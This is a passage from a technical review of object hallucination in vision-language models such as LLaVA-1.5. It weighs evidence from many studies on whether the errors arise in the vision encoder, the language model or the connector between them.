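CLIP scores below chance on pairs because it tends to give the same caption the higher score for both pictures, so it gets one right and the other wrong. This would happen if the encoder gave both pictures identical features. But LLaVA-1.5 solved nearly all the left/right pairs with the same encoder weights, so the encoder's features must have contained the difference between the pictures.

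CLIP reduces each picture to a single summary vector and compares it with the caption's vector in one step, while LLaVA-1.5 passes the encoder's 576 patch vectors through a connector and a language model. The rule for selecting MMVP's image pairs compares only the summary vectors, so it doesn't measure how much the patch vectors of a pair differ.

Li and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's problem was just a lack of good training data or a good text encoder. They fine-tuned it on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen, added captions with left and right swapped, and replaced the text encoder with a converted Llama 2 language model. Its accuracy on left/right questions stayed near chance. They suggest that CLIP is limited by how it matches images with text, which reduces the relation between them to one similarity score.

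Two other papers support the point that poor matching by CLIP does not prove that information is missing. According to *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025), a version of LLaVA reached 78% on FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, although its CLIP model matched those charts with text at close to chance accuracy. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can tell from CLIP's image vectors which attribute belongs to which object.

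The What'sUp results show what a system can extract from the features, but not what it extracts reliably. Li and colleagues used the wording that worked best, and with other wordings LLaVA-1.5 did badly on the on/under pairs. Phi-3-V, a smaller system also trained with a frozen encoder, solved every left/right pair but only 13.7% of the front/behind pairs.

LLaVA-1.5's answers on MMVP were not random guesses, although it solved 25.3% of pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. It answered 185 of the 300 individual questions correctly (61.7%) and got both questions right in 38 of the 150 pairs. It therefore got one question right in 109 pairs and neither right in 3. Random guessing would produce about 75 half-right pairs, with the rest split evenly between completely right and completely wrong. Assuming that LLaVA-1.5 always chose one of the two options, it gave the same answer to both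 pictures in the 109 half-right pairs. It gave different answers in the other 41 pairs, and both answers were correct in 38 of them.

Those 109 pairs are what one would expect if the encoder had lost the difference. A small visual difference that fails to overcome the language prior would produce the same result. To find out which it was, Li and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the answers. They counted a pair as solved if the correct option was relatively more probable for its own picture than for the other one, even if the model's final answer was the same for both. By this looser standard, where guessing gives 50%, LLaVA-1.5 solved 73.3% of the pairs. Suppose that it had usable information for a share $k$ of the pairs and guessed on the rest:

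$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.733 \;\Rightarrow\; k \approx 0.47$$

So the visual difference had some effect on the output for roughly half of the pairs. The other half show no sign of such an effect, and the encoder could still be the source of those errors.

Two further experiments changed the MMVP score without changing the encoder. Li and colleagues first altered how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its words, giving the picture more weight relative to the language prior. This raised the score to 31.3%, the same as Tong and colleagues had reached by adding DINOv2. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 to compress each picture into one vector, much as CLIP does. This version solved 30.0% of the pairs when the prompt included the question, but only 9.3% when it didn't. A vector computed without the question must cover every possible question, so it can lose a detail that the patch vectors still contain.

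### Testing CLIP on altered captions

MMVP covers many kinds of visual error. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024; not the LLaVA group) tests specifically for object hallucination. Its benchmark, OHD-Caps, has 500 test pictures each from COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps, whose pictures include objects outside COCO's categories. Each picture has one true caption and 27 altered ones. GPT-4 wrote 21 of these by inserting one to three absent objects, which the researchers selected using POPE's three methods. For the other six, GPT-4 removed objects or changed other details.

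CLIP passes on a picture if the true caption gets the highest similarity score of all 28. The common version, ViT-L/14, passed on 19.0% of pictures, against 3.6% by chance. SigLIP's best version reached 39.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to CLIP's training objective. For an image vector $I$ and its true caption $T^+$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(I \cdot T^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{T} \exp(I \cdot T/\tau)}$$

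where $T$ runs over all captions in the training batch and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss approaches zero once the true caption scores well above the others. The others describe different pictures, usually with quite different content, so CLIP can do well without learning whether a street scene contains a backpack.

This is a plausible reason for an encoder to neglect small objects, but the 19.0% figure exaggerates the problem because CLIP fails a picture if it gets even one of 27 comparisons wrong. If the comparisons were independent, a model that got 94% of them right would pass on only about 19% of pictures. Because they are not independent, CLIP's real success rate per comparison is probably lower than 94%, but it could still be far above 19%. Some failures are also not hallucinations. For example, one true caption describes a person on a snowboard weaving down a slope, and the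 version with the person removed says that a snowboard glides down the slope. Preferring the second caption would be closer to overlooking the person than to inventing something.

The test uses both of CLIP's encoders, but LLaVA uses only the image encoder. A low score may mean that the image vector lacks the information, or that the text encoder gives nearly the same vector to a caption that mentions a backpack and one that doesn't. Only the first problem would affect LLaVA.

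Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 16,000 pictures with captions altered in the same way. The CLIP version that LLaVA-1.5 uses improved from 23.3% to 88.8% on OHD-Caps. They put the fine-tuned encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and trained the system from scratch, so the connector and the language model could adapt to it. On POPE-style questions about NoCaps pictures, the system's F1 score rose only from 80.2 to 83.2.

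F1 understates the effect on hallucination, however. The last two columns below follow approximately from the published precision and recall.

| Pictures | F1, before and after | Absent objects affirmed, per 100 | Present objects missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 86.7 → 88.2 | 21 → 10 | 8 → 13 |
| Flickr30K | 79.5 → 83.5 | 46 → 18 | 3 → 14 |
| NoCaps | 80.2 → 83.2 | 37 → 19 | 8 → 15 |

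The new encoder cut false yes answers about objects by about half or more, but the model also missed more objects that were present. A greater tendency to answer no explains only part of the drop, because overall accuracy on NoCaps also rose, from 76.7% to 82.6%. The encoder had a much smaller effect on long, free-form captions, where the share of COCO captions with a hallucinated object fell from 58.2% to 56.8%.

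It is less clear that the fine-tuning improved what the encoder extracts from a picture. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) examines the same fine-tuned CLIP and finds that using it does not necessarily improve the full system. The fine-tuning shifted the image vectors by similar amounts whether the original CLIP had got the picture right or wrong. However, the text vectors for captions containing hallucinated objects changed differently from those for true captions. The paper suggests that the fine-tuning mainly made CLIP's text encoder better at telling captions apart.

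The speed of the improvement fits this reading. Liu and colleagues found that training on only 160 pictures raised the large CLIP model's OHD-Caps score from about 20% to 60%. An encoder is unlikely to have learned to recognise many new objects from so few pictures. GPT-4 wrote the altered captions for both training and testing, so CLIP's text half may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's edits, and the published experiments do not rule this out. The change in LLaVA-1.5's yes-or-no answers must come from the image half, but the jump from 23.3% to 88.8% is a poor measure of how much that half improved.

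### Changing the encoder inside a system

Xu and colleagues argue most recently that the vision encoder is the source, based on a study of LLaVA-1.5 as a whole. They asked the model ten POPE-style questions about each picture and compared 500 pictures on which it answered everything correctly with 500 on which it made at least one error. The average cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and that of its true caption was 0.158 for the pictures without errors and −0.122 for those with errors. They conclude that hallucinations are associated with inaccurate visual features.

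The comparison has two weaknesses. It counts a picture as hallucinated after any wrong answer, including a miss. Crowded pictures also probably lead to more wrong answers and match a short caption less closely, so the low similarity may not cause the errors. Xu and colleagues describe the finding as misalignment between image and text, which could come from the connector as easily as from the encoder.

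They also used heat maps to show which regions of a picture influenced the answer. Compared with maps for correct answers, entropy (a measure of how spread out a map is) was 5.1% higher when the system wrongly denied that an object was present and 6.2% lower when it wrongly affirmed it. The method works backwards from the system's output, so the maps reflect how the language model uses the features as well as the features themselves.

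*SDCD* (2026) locates a cause more specifically in the encoder, arguing that encoders fall back on local texture when a picture offers no reliable overall structure. This is much like the "bag of patches" that LLaVA's makers suspected behind the yogurt error. As evidence, the paper reports that disturbing a picture's spatial layout quickly lowers the scores of words for real objects but not of words for hallucinated ones. That would be expected if hallucinated words came from texture, but also if they came from the language prior, which does not depend on the layout.

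Xu and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from intervening on the visual input and measuring the average accuracy on POPE's three splits.

| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | Average POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Noise added to the picture | 0.739 |
| Picture reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 0.751 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 0.822 |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 0.864 |

LLaVA-1.5's drops in performance on noisy and shrunken pictures show that it uses what the encoder provides. Because noise and shrinking remove information before the encoder processes the picture, the drops are not evidence that the encoder loses information from clear pictures.

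The two encoder swaps are more relevant, and their effects are small. The stronger encoder removed 2.2 of 15.8 percentage points of error, or about a seventh. The encoder's share could be larger, because some of the remaining error comes from POPE's wrong labels and SigLIP has weaknesses of its own. The paper reports only accuracy for these tests, so it is unclear whether the stronger encoder reduced hallucinations, misses or both.

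Xu and colleagues also do not report whether they retrained the connector after each swap. Some retraining seems unavoidable because the three encoders produce feature vectors of different lengths. So the swaps, like the LLaVA-NeXT comparison, do not separate the encoder's effect from the connector's. Xu and colleagues call the results causal evidence that the quality of visual features affects object hallucination, which is fair for the visual pathway as a whole.

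Very small perturbations are enough to flip LLaVA-1.5's answers, which also suggests that many of those answers rest on fragile visual evidence. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on such perturbed pictures, average POPE accuracy rose from 0.842 to 0.881. It reached only 0.849 when they used false captions as the negative examples instead, so the visual contrast mattered. But the fine-tuning updated the encoder, the connector and the language model together, with a learning rate 20 times higher for the language model than for the encoder. The improvement could therefore have come largely from changes to the language model, even though the training examples targeted vision.

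## The view that the language model is the source

A system can name an absent object even when its visual features count against that object, because the words already written also affect the next word. Suppose a photograph shows a knife and a spoon, and the system has written "On the table there is a knife and". In ordinary English, "a fork" is a much more likely continuation than "a spoon". The invented scores below show how the text and the picture combine.

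| Next object | Score from the text | Score from the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| spoon | 3.0 | +0.5 | 3.5 |

The image gives "spoon" a 1.5-point advantage and the text gives "fork" a 2-point advantage, so "fork" scores 0.5 points higher. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, so "fork" is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely as "spoon". A system that always picks the most probable word writes "fork".

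No real network keeps two separate columns like these. But if a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule splits them in the same way. With $v$ for the picture and $t$ for the text so far:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{fork} \mid v,t)}{p(\text{spoon} \mid v,t)} = \log\frac{p(\text{fork} \mid t)}{p(\text{spoon} \mid t)} + \log\frac{p(v \mid \text{fork},t)}{p(v \mid \text{spoon},t)}$$

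The first term on the right is the language prior, and the second measures how much better the picture fits one word than the other.

The sum also shows why it is hard to tell which component caused an error. The fork would disappear if the text favoured it by 1 point instead of 2, or if the image favoured the spoon by 2.5 points instead of 1.5. An error that follows the prior may therefore mean that the encoder or the connector supplied too little visual evidence. Attributing the error to the language model in particular requires showing that it received enough evidence and failed to use it.

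The prompt can also mislead a system, which is a different fault. If a user asks what colour the fork is when the image contains no fork, the suggestion comes from the question, so a model with no stored association between knives and forks could still make the error.

### The analysis of 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues examined almost the same error when they introduced CHAIR. A captioning system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. They trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text model's top predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, so the captioning system's error resembled one the text model would make.

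To test whether this held generally, they removed parts from one captioning system step by step. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. Versions that hallucinated more made errors that were also likely under the text model, while the errors of versions that hallucinated less were more like the image model's.

This is good evidence that priors shape the errors, but weaker evidence that they cause them. Several of the removed parts supplied visual detail, and losing that detail would make errors more text-like even if the prior stayed the same. The 2018 systems also learned their language from COCO captions and had no separately trained language model to inherit errors from.

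### Why errors gather late in a caption

The text's influence on the next word can grow as a system writes more of a caption. If the caption already mentions a plate and a napkin, the text might put "fork" ahead by 3 points instead of 2, which would raise its overall lead from 0.5 to 1.5 with no change in the picture. A hallucinated word can have the same effect. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked a system from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one changed in 47.3% of cases. In some captions, a hallucinated cat had led to a hallucinated chair.

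*CRoPS* (2026) measures the image's influence by comparing next-token probabilities with and without the visual tokens. The difference shrinks sharply as the caption gets longer. The obvious explanation is that the language prior takes over, but *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) offers another, which is that text already written can carry visual evidence forward. In its experiments, losing access to the image hurt models less if the earlier text stated the attributes they needed for the current question. A correct earlier answer that left out those attributes did not help. So a model may depend less on the image late in a caption partly because the earlier text already contains the visual details it needs.

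*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines whether length itself causes hallucinations. When LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and an early Qwen model described 500 COCO pictures, hallucinated objects clustered towards the end of the response. The errors moved earlier when the researchers cropped each picture to the middle third of its area, and when the prompt already contained two sentences about the picture and asked for other details. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the need to keep a description coherent and complete drives the errors more than length does.

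The second experiment cannot separate the two because the extra sentences also lengthen the text the model reads. The cropping result is stronger. A cropped picture has fewer recognisable objects, so a system that keeps writing runs out of them sooner. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) finds a matching pattern in ordinary captions, where real objects become scarcer as hallucinated ones become more frequent.

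The invented objects are also far from random. When Zheng and colleagues gave five different prompts for each picture, about 30% of the hallucinations were objects that appeared in only one of the five responses, and the rest appeared in at least two. The picture must therefore affect which objects are invented. Either it shows a kind of scene whose usual contents the language model fills in, or its features resemble those of the absent object.

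### Looking inside the layers

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network follows attention and transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research on text models found that feed-forward networks store factual associations, so they are a natural place to look for priors.

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 questions from POPE's adversarial split. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to the vectors inside the network. This gives a provisional score for "yes" and "no" before and after each part of each layer. For every part they computed

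$$C = \Delta(\text{correct answer}) - \Delta(\text{wrong answer})$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in score that the part produces. A positive $C$ means a push towards the correct answer.

| Final answer | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (40 questions) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Wrong (10 questions) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

When the final answer is wrong, some part of the network must have pushed towards it. The analysis adds that attention still pushed slightly towards the correct answer, while the feed-forward networks in the middle and later layers did not. Guo and colleagues conclude that these networks bring in the language prior and override the visual evidence.

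Ten wrong answers are a small sample, and the same layers gave the strongest push towards the correct answer on the other 40 questions. By layer 16, attention has already mixed information from the picture into the vectors, so the feed-forward networks are not working on text alone. They could be amplifying whatever weak preference reaches them, including a mistaken visual one. Running the same questions without a picture would test more directly whether the push comes from the prior.

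The remedy based on this finding has mostly small effects. For yes-or-no questions, Guo and colleagues cut the feed-forward output of layer 18 by 60%, and LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions went from 85.1% to 85.2%. For captions, they removed the output of one later layer. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions covered slightly fewer real objects. The share fell more for InstructBLIP, from 63.4% to 49.2%, but rose for InternVL3-8B, from 29.2% to 31.0%. If a few feed-forward layers were the main source of hallucination in every system, weakening one of them should help more reliably, although the remaining layers may compensate.

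Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, ran a larger experiment on five models: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3. (They are neither the LLaVA group nor the group that fine-tuned CLIP.) Their method, activation patching, needs three runs per question:

1. The model answers normally, and the researchers record the output of every attention and feed-forward part.
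2. They add enough noise to the visual tokens to bring accuracy down to chance.
3. They repeat the noisy run with the output of one part copied from the normal run, and measure how far the answer moves.

They tested each model on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions and found between 26 and 48 parts whose effect differed reliably between correct answers and hallucinations. They call the parts with more effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with more effect on hallucinations the hallucination pathway.

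They then scaled down the output of the hallucination pathway, using 100 new questions to choose the settings and another 400 to test them. Hallucinations fell by 40% in LLaVA and by up to 76% in Llama-3.2-Vision, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen parts did not systematically reduce hallucinations in the three models they tried.

These are relative reductions from low starting points. LLaVA's rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, at most eight answers in 400, and only after the researchers limited the change to the ten strongest parts. Scaling down all 30 had lowered accuracy by 9 points. Where hallucinations fell and accuracy did not rise, misses must have risen by at least as much, so some of the effect is probably a greater tendency to answer no. On AMBER, a benchmark with several types of error, the same settings reduced false claims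 about relations by 36% to 47% in three of the models, but clearly reduced attribute errors in only two.

One result fits poorly with a simple language-prior account. In all five models, when the normal answer was a hallucination, restoring parts of the grounding pathway moved the noisy run towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the prior had redirected what these parts encode. But the procedure restores information from the clear picture. If the prior alone had caused the error, the noisy run should already have favoured the wrong answer, and restoring clear visual information should not have pushed it further that way. A plainer reading is that, for these pictures, the visual information itself supported the absent object. Part of the effect is automatic, though, because the researchers had selected questions on which the clear picture led to a wrong answer.

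Even when the responsible parts are inside the language model, they may have gone wrong during multimodal training rather than text-only training. The layer-by-layer patterns of the two InternVL3 models were no more alike than those of unrelated models. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the pathways develop during multimodal training.

### Does subtracting the prior help?

If priors cause hallucinations, removing their influence from the model's scores should reduce the errors. Contrastive decoding tries to do this by running the model a second time with a distorted picture or a misleading instruction, then subtracting the resulting scores from the normal ones. *NoLan* (2026) offers some support for the idea, reporting that outputs with and without the image are more alike when a model hallucinates.

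The benchmark gains that many papers report from contrastive decoding are poor evidence for the theory behind it. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that the subtraction shifts the scores in a way unrelated to whether a question will produce a hallucination. In captions, the improvement comes from an accompanying rule that discards improbable words. That rule makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. When Guo and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their comparison, a well-known contrastive method raised the share of LLaVA captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8% to 58.6%.

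### Pictures that contradict expectations

On ordinary pictures the prior and the image usually agree, so a correct answer could come from either. Researchers therefore make pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. *CounterCount* (2026) does this with synthetic images in which a familiar subject has an unusual number of some part. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal versions to 49.5% on altered ones, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. People still answered nearly all the questions correctly. Directing the models' attention to the relevant region moved their answers towards the image, which suggests that they had some usable evidence but gave it too little weight.

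In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 27 classic visual illusions. In a typical illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because of the shapes around them. Models often answer correctly that the circles are the same size. The researchers then altered the pictures to reverse the correct answer. They also made control versions of the original and altered pictures without the surrounding shapes that create the illusion. A model got credit only if it answered two opposite questions correctly, such as "same?" and "different?", so random guessing scores 25%.

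| Model | Illusion, original (%) | Illusion, altered (%) | Control, original (%) | Control, altered (%) | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

The last column divides the drop on illusions by the drop on controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell about twice as much on pictures that looked like famous illusions as on controls, and its 4.5% on those pictures is so far below chance that it must have kept giving the memorised answer. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about as much on the controls, which had no illusion to remember. The small Qwen model did badly on altered pictures of both kinds. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory dominates in GPT-5, that memory and perception compete in Claude, and that the Qwen models are limited by their vision.

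Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered its accuracy on the original ones by 84 points. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the model can detect the difference once it stops relying on recall. However, a model that had begun to compare the shapes should have done well on both sets, so the instruction seems mainly to have replaced one default answer with the other.

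The illusion results also fit the idea of a language prior only loosely. The question is worded the same way for illusions and controls, so the text alone cannot trigger the memorised answer. The system first has to recognise the illusion in the picture, and that visual cue then retrieves the stored knowledge.

### Stored expectations and misleading prompts

A wrong number could also come from the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture that shows three. The models often correct the prompt when there are few objects, but follow it more often as the number of objects grows. Disabling a small set of attention heads reduced these errors by at least 40% in the three models studied. Those heads copy from the prompt, so the result does not show where a model stores its expectations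 about the world.

*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions in which the picture, the prompt and stored knowledge each support a different answer, so a model's answer shows which source it followed. One item about a number of objects offers four, six and eight as answers. The usual number is four, the prompt implies six and the picture shows eight. In a second version, the prompt implies eight and the picture shows six. The benchmark has 300 such items, each with two versions.

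Among 11 open models, the share of answers that matched stored knowledge ranged from 18.2% for Gemma 4 31B to 52.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share that followed the misleading prompt ranged from 1.8% to 39.6% and was the smaller of the two in every model. Between the 2-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, the share that followed the prompt fell from 39.6% to 6.5%. The share that matched stored knowledge fell only from 42.5% to 29.6%, after rising to 47.7% in the 4-billion version.

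The design probably inflates the figures for stored knowledge. The usual answer is always option A, and language models are often biased toward particular option letters. Before the main test, Lu and colleagues check that each model can answer a normal version of the item and holds the expected prior, but the correct answer in both checks is also option A. A model that always chose A would pass the checks and then appear to rely on stored knowledge every time. The checks also do not show that a model can count eight objects in the unusual picture. If it cannot, the usual number is a sensible guess, and the weakness is in vision. The comparison between prompt-driven and image-driven answers is more reliable, because those answers swap between options B and C.

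### Wrong colours and wrong materials

A prior might explain why a model invents objects without explaining why it misdescribes real ones. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested this with 10,791 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether a jacket is leather when it is not. They estimated the prior in three models by asking each question with a plain grey image and recording how strongly the model favoured "yes".

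This prior hardly predicted which questions the models would get wrong, with rank correlations between 0.066 and 0.177 (0 means no relationship). Zhang and colleagues contrast these with correlations of 0.755 to 0.835 for what they call the visual signal. That comparison is not informative, because their visual signal is the model's preference for "yes" over "no" when it has the real picture, which is its answer in numerical form. The same problem affects their 278 cases where the grey image favoured "yes", the real picture favoured "no" and no hallucination occurred, since hallucination was impossible in those cases by definition.

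The weak correlation for the prior means that differences in the prior between questions explain little of which questions the model gets wrong, but it does not rule out the prior as a cause of errors. If the text favoured "yes" by the same amount on every question, it would cause many errors and still show no correlation with them.

The prior did matter for colours. Colour words that the model favoured more on a grey image also had higher rates of false "yes" answers, with a correlation of 0.42 across 49 words. Subtracting a tuned share of the prior from the score cut LLaVA-1.5's false colour answers from 47.2% to 29.8% and raised its overall accuracy from 65.8% to 68.9%. For material words, the correlation was 0.034, and the same subtraction changed nothing in two of the three models. False reports of materials such as leather or rubber therefore come mostly from something other than a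 general expectation of those words.

### Larger language models

Changing the size of the language model is a cruder test. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, compared versions of LLaVA whose language models had 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. The share of detailed captions, about 100 words long, that contained a hallucinated object was 82%, 79% and 82%, respectively. For InstructBLIP, the share fell from 72% to 64% when the language model grew from 7 to 13 billion weights. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the gains were too inconsistent for the language model to be a primary factor.

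Their yes-or-no results were less negative. The published precision and recall imply that LLaVA's false yes answers on POPE's adversarial split fell from about 80 per 100 absent objects to 63 and then 58. More importantly, size is a poor measure of the prior's strength. A larger model may have stronger expectations but also use the image better, and the two effects could cancel out.

Increasing the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels a side reduced hallucinated captions from 74% to 64% in another version of LLaVA, so visual detail also matters. Zhai and colleagues connect visual detail to the language model's guessing through the training data. Some training captions name objects that are too small or too hidden for the encoder to pick up. On their account, the system cannot learn to link these words to the visual features, so paired training teaches the language model to guess them from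 the surrounding words.

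## The view that the connection between them is the source

A vision encoder and a language model can each work well alone but poorly together. On this account, the encoder's features contain the information needed to answer a question, and the language model is capable of answering it, but the language model cannot properly use the connector's output. For example, LLaVA's encoder may have captured that the yogurt in the refrigerator was plain, but the connector may have passed this on in a form the language model had not learned to use.

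### Losing a detail or garbling it

The connection can fail in two ways. A connector $C$ loses information if two pictures with different encoder features come out of it the same:

$$f(v_1) \neq f(v_2) \quad \text{but} \quad C(f(v_1)) = C(f(v_2))$$

Training the language model cannot then recover the difference. In the other kind of failure, which more training could fix, the connector's outputs still differ, but the language model does not use the difference or uses it incorrectly.

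LLaVA's original connector probably loses very little. In the version with 7 billion weights, its matrix $W$ turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into a longer one of 4,096. Provided that the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, a second matrix recovers the encoder's features exactly:

$$Z_v = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top H_v$$

LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector also widens the vectors, but the formula does not cover it because it has a nonlinear step. A Q-Former passes on less than a tenth of the numbers it receives, so it has to discard something.

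Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how far connectors rearrange the features. They listed the pictures most similar to each picture before and after the connector, and counted how many were on both lists. The overlap was around half for LLaVA and Idefics2, another open system, and only about a tenth for Qwen2.5-VL. Although Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the features most, it made them more useful for finding photographs of the same bird species, raising the success rate from 11.7% to 26.4%. LLaVA's success rate fell from 21.8% before the connector to 17.2% after it.

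Their second measure comes closer to measuring information loss. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output, and found that poorly reconstructed regions tended to go with wrong answers. In one case LLaVA misread a number, and several patches showing the correct answer were among the worst reconstructed. A poor reconstruction can also mean that the network did not learn to recover a detail that was still there, so the measure overstates the loss by an unknown amount.

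### Testing LLaVA part by part

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the language model, the encoder and the connector of LLaVA-1.5 separately in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. To test the language model, they replaced each POPE picture with a list of the objects in it. They also used labels from the Visual Genome dataset to write yes-or-no questions about attributes ("Is the dog red in the image?") and relations, and gave the model the labelled objects, attributes and relations as text.

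| Input | Language model | POPE, random (%) | POPE, adversarial (%) | Attributes (%) | Relations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | LLaVA's, 7B | 87.42 | 85.13 | 64.67 | 67.57 |
| Text | LLaVA's, 7B | 100.00 | 99.67 | 68.29 | 63.20 |
| Text | Original Vicuna, 7B | 92.67 | 93.00 | 57.23 | 79.50 |
| Picture | LLaVA's, 13B | 91.33 | 84.33 | 55.99 | 56.40 |
| Text | LLaVA's, 13B | 99.67 | 99.33 | 75.41 | 84.30 |

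(The table omits the original 13B Vicuna, for which the paper gives exactly 87.90% on three different tests, probably a copying error.)

Jing and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect POPE scores that the language model is sound and that the encoder or the connector causes most hallucinations. The scores don't establish this, because a model given a list of objects only has to check whether "fork" is on it. The list also comes from the same COCO labels as POPE's correct answers, so it gives the model the answers. Some of those labels are wrong, so a system that saw every picture correctly could not have scored 100%.

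The test also leaves out cases like the knife-and-spoon example, where the language prior outweighed the visual evidence. An explicit list would outweigh almost any prior, so a language model could score perfectly with a list and still go wrong whenever the visual evidence is weak.

The relation questions count against the conclusion more directly. The 7B model did worse with a correct description (63.20%) than with the picture (67.57%), so it makes at least some of its relation errors even when the information it receives is right. The original Vicuna scored 79.50% with the same descriptions, which suggests that LLaVA's training made the language model worse at this task. The 13B model fits the paper's account much better, since it scored not far above chance with pictures but reached 84.30% with text.

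To test the encoder, Jing and colleagues gave CLIP two sentences about each picture, one naming an object in it and one naming an absent object. CLIP scored the true sentence higher in 83.33% of cases on the random split. In one failure, it gave "a bed is in the image" a probability of 0.82, and LLaVA also reported the bed. They take this as evidence that the encoder hallucinates. Yet LLaVA-13B, which uses the same encoder, scored 91.33% on that split, even though it had to judge one object at a time, which is usually harder than choosing between two. As with the left/right photographs, the encoder's features must contain more information than CLIP uses when it matches images to text.

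For the connector, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal features. They trained one set on the features before the connector and one on the features after it. Accuracy fell from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and by less on two collections of small pictures. All three drops are under 2% of the original score. The quantity that such a comparison estimates is

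$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\Phi \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \Phi)$$

where $Y$ is the label, $\Phi$ the features, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in a family $\mathcal{V}$, here the linear classifiers.

The result agrees with the matrix argument that little is lost, but it has two limits. First, the probes predict one label per picture, usually its main subject, which a connector is least likely to lose. A fork at the edge of a table is a harder case. Second, the dispute is about what the language model can use, and a linear classifier may be able to use information that the language model cannot. A more direct test would probe one system at every stage for the objects it gets wrong.

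### Low similarity to text

Jing and colleagues argue from cosine similarity that the connector is nevertheless at fault. They compared projected image features with the embeddings of the picture's caption and found similarities of 0.03 to 0.06, close to the zero expected of unrelated vectors. They reason that LLaVA does well with text, so a picture whose vector matched its caption's would work as well as the caption. This makes high similarity sufficient for good answers but not necessary, because a network can learn to use vectors that are very unlike word embeddings. They also give no figures for pictures paired with the wrong captions, which would show whether the small similarity reflects the picture's content.

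Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, found that plain word embeddings are a poor basis for interpreting visual tokens. They built nine systems from three frozen vision encoders and three frozen language models, training only the connector, and added six existing systems. They compared each visual token with the vectors that words acquire inside the language model while it reads a sentence. The token for part of a tall building, for example, lay close to "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the picture. It accepted 68% of visual tokens when the researchers used these in-sentence vectors and 32% when they used plain word embeddings.

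Visual tokens entering the first layer were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, roughly the eighth to the sixteenth. The connector's output therefore seems closer to processed meaning than to raw words, and comparing it with raw words will make it look unreadable. The 68% still does not measure how well the language model uses the tokens. GPT-5 also accepted words that matched something elsewhere in the picture, and the nine frozen systems' captions averaged only 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for an off-the-shelf Qwen model.

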